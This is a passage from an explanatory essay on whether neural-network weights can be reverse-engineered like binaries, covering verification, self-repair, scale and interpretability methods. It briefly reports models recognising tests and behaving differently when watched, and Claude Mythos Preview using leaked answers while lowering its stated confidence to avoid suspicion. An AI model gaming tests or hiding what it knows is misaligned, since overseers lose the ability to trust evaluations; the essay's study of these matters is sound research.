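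Such networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. One in the competition's tests classified 83.5% of a standard set of small pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, a tool could also prove that changing every colour value by up to 2/255 of its range would not lead to a wrong answer. When the permitted change was four times as large, the highest accuracy was 57.7% and the highest proven share was 35.5%, from two different networks. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these pictures correctly. The proofs also depend on a precise definition of a wrong answer, which is hard to give for deception.

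## Arguments over whether weights can be read like binaries

Tools can still verify only networks that are small or inaccurate, so researchers who want to explain a leading model's behavior have to study weights that nobody designed to be checked. They disagree about how much of such a model they will ever be able to read.

### Ambitious and pragmatic aims

Olah expects interpretability to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, but still possible. Dario Amodei, who founded Anthropic with Olah and others, gave a timeline in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He bet that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably diagnoses problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems by 2027. A scan that finds most problems would be very useful, but it would fall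 short of Olah's aim of ruling out a behaviour in every situation.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal in 2025, as Nanda explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team now picks tasks with measurable results and tries the simplest methods first. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had found the direction with a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about the model's internal workings. Nanda's team acknowledges that side effects of altering the activations are hard to rule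 out in such experiments.

Acting on partial understanding can also backfire. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes an attempt to make Claude Mythos Preview less aggressive by blocking its features for security risks and unsafe code. The model became more aggressive, apparently because those features had helped it avoid risky actions.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summed up Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead". In its own statement, the team is milder, calling ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and saying that such work need not stop.

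Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They want researchers to start from patterns across many neurons and to spend less on tracing mechanisms. One of their examples is a 2023 study in which researchers worked for months to find the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

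Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious aim in 2025. As Barez and colleagues describe the argument, partial understanding cannot guarantee that a future model is safe, because the unexplained part may cause a failure. Gao proposes starting with loose standards for explanations and tightening them as methods improve, and accepts that current tools are far from good enough. In *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Kowalska and Kwaśnicka likewise find that most research covers only fragments of the full task.

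According to Astral Codex Ten, the field began to feel exciting again in 2026 after two disappointing years. But some of the new interest is in AI models trained to describe another model's activations in English, which can give useful answers without explaining the weights. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still treated the ambitious and pragmatic approaches as separate programmes and recommended neither for every purpose.

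### No author and no sharp boundaries

An analyst studying a binary can ask what its programmer was trying to do. Amodei quotes Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares developers to gardeners who choose the trellis but not the exact shape of the plant. But a mechanism can be explained even if nobody designed it. Biologists can explain how a heart pumps blood, and nobody programmed the network that adds numbers by rotating them around a circle. That network had only one narrow task, so it shows that training can produce a readable algorithm but not that a language model is made up of such algorithms.

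Another objection is that networks spread each computation over too many parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a more concentrated computation when they asked four language models whether statements were true. The answer depended largely on a single neuron in one model and on a pair of neurons in each of the others. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from an opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. These neurons are worth finding, but an explanation based on them alone would leave out nearly half of the effect.

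It is also unclear how useful an approximate explanation is. A matching decompilation is finished when it compiles to identical bytes. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and some of its designs reduced the reconstruction error, but the team still could not say how small the error had to be or what a given improvement allowed anyone to do. Gao's plan to gradually tighten standards gives researchers a direction but does not settle this question.

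### When other parts make up for a loss

Researchers often judge how important a part of a neural network is by removing it. This can mislead them if other parts compensate, an effect called self-repair. Programs can have backups too, but they normally contain instructions, readable by an analyst, that detect the failure and switch to the backup.

Three attention heads help GPT-2 small complete the sentences about John and Mary by copying the right name to the output. The model normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and this margin changed by only 0.28. The heads looked unimportant because eight others had made up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added up.

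Larger models also compensate for removed parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. The model's developers had not randomly switched off parts of it during training, a common technique that might have taught it to cope with losses. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models also partly compensate for the removal of many individual attention heads.

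Gong and colleagues developed a way to find the backup heads. They measured the damage from removing each head in the intact model and again after removing the three main heads, then ranked the heads by how much the damage grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Researchers must already know the main heads to use this method.

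Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. They changed the signal from the key neurons in small steps, using a number λ that is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the difference between true and false is gone, and −1 when the signal is that of the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later part contributed to the right answer:

E = own + γλ

Suppose a part has own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. In the normal model it contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which counts against the right answer. Without the signal, it contributes 0.5. The same rule produces both results, but someone who compared only the results might think the part had changed its behavior to compensate for the missing signal.

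Of 81 parts that the key neurons could influence, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of these had a negative γ. So did seven of the ten heads the researchers could test in GPT-2 small. The researchers could also partly predict the size of γ from the weights alone, which suggests that they may be able to anticipate some self-repair without removing anything. The rule holds only while the signal stays within its normal range. The researchers also selected the 81 parts for their connection to words about truth and falsehood, so other parts may behave differently.

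### Too large for a short explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce a leading model's terabytes of weights to an explanation of less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph. They argue that if someone could, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Counting supports their view, because almost no one-terabyte file can have an exact description that short. There are 2^8,000,000,000,000 possible files of that size but only 2^8,000 possible texts of 1,000 bytes.

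The same is true of large binaries, though, and Olah never promised short explanations. A long explanation can still be useful if people can look up the part they need. A system that contains many facts isn't necessarily hard to understand, either. One sentence can explain how to use a phone book with a million numbers in it. Similarly, if a model stored all its facts in the same way, researchers could explain that method once. A million rules of thumb that each worked differently would be much harder to explain.

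Either way, there is too much work for people to do alone. Amodei says that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. At one minute per feature and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need 250 years to examine 30 million features and more than 8,000 years to examine a billion.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that a summary leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious problem for pruned circuits and programs, but it also affects Hendrycks and Hiscott's own alternative, because a direction for honesty derived from examples may miss kinds of dishonesty that the examples did not include. Gao also worries about unexplained cases but concludes that researchers need a more complete explanation.

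### Operating systems as a test of Olah's argument

Olah responds to the problem of size by arguing that compiled operating systems are also very large, and that "we're often able to eventually understand them". The essay gives no example, but people have done this for small systems. In 1983 Ian Logan and Frank O'Hara published an explanation of all the machine code built into the Sinclair ZX Spectrum, a home computer. The code took up 16 kilobytes, including the BASIC programming language and the routines for the keyboard, screen and cassette tape.

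A modern desktop system is many thousands of times larger, and nobody appears to have published a comparable explanation of one from its binary. Wine's developers have reproduced much of what Windows does without reading its machine code. The GoldenEye volunteers recovered a whole program, but it was a single game. Programmers understand Linux from its source code, and each of them knows only some parts well.

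Olah is right if understanding an operating system means being able to work out any part of it when necessary. The claim is much less certain if understanding means knowing the whole system, which is needed to show that no part of it ever does a certain thing. Dividing the work among people also requires parts that they can study separately. An analyst can read the code that controls a printer without reading the code that plays sound, but in most neural networks, nearly every weight is used in every run.

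### What makes networks easier to study

Interpretability researchers have complete access to a network's weights and activations and, as McGrath and colleagues point out, can also make long series of changes quickly. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) conclude that the main obstacle is complexity, not opacity. They expect a physics-like theory that predicts overall properties of training, and they leave individual mechanisms to interpretability, which they compare to biology.

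Researchers have complete access to a neural network, which is a great advantage over studying a brain. The advantage over studying a binary is smaller, because an analyst with a debugger has much the same access to a running program.

Developers save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can use to watch a mechanism form. A shipped binary contains no comparable record of how its programmers wrote it. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which features sometimes revealed emergent misalignment before behavioural tests did. They also say that researchers still struggle to obtain checkpoints.

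AI can do much of the reading that people don't have time for. One model can label a feature, and a second can predict from the label alone how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. The system then compares these predictions with the real activations. Barez and colleagues warn that the first model may repeat the same mistake across every feature, and suggest that experts check a random sample of perhaps 5%. With 30 million features, checking that sample at a minute per feature would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work.

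Models that describe activations in English can be faster still. Astral Codex Ten recounts a test in which Claude Mythos Preview came across the answers. The description of its activations included the idea that a very confident answer would look suspicious, and the model then gave the right answer with low confidence. But the models that write these descriptions are themselves networks nobody can fully read, and they tend to guess when they lack information.

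### Brain research methods on a processor

Even complete access to a system does not guarantee that the usual methods will reveal how it works. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected.

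Engineers understand this processor completely. It repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes the values in its registers or memory accordingly. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would reveal any of this as the processor started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Force one transistor at a time to stay on | 1,560 transistors stopped every game from starting, and 186 stopped only one | No transistor is specific to a game. They do small jobs, such as helping to add numbers |
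| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few seemed to respond strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct connection with brightness |
| Check whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, it missed that the accumulator also affects the registers |
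| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the processor's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | How the processor carries out an instruction |

Interpretability researchers use similar methods when they remove neurons, label neurons by the inputs that activate them, and break activations down into features. The processor results looked much like published findings about brains, so they would probably have seemed convincing to anyone who didn't already know how the processor worked.

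The experiment is not a fair test of everything interpretability researchers do. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start of each game and never ran code that isolated a single operation, which they say would have made their results more meaningful. Interpretability researchers can isolate a difference by comparing prompts, such as one about France and one about Italy. Olah also compares the processor to a network's architecture and the program to its weights. The experiment's methods did not examine the games' code, which is what distinguishes Donkey Kong from Pitfall. Training can also make a neuron specialise in one task, whereas a transistor works the same way whichever game is running.

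Jonas and Kording recommend trying methods on systems that people already understand. Otherwise, researchers can't tell when a regular and plausible result is irrelevant. Networks compiled with Tracr allow such a test, though their weights are unusually tidy. Models with planted behaviours are more realistic, but the people who planted a behaviour usually don't know which weights produce it. They can check whether a method finds the behaviour, but not whether the method explains it correctly.
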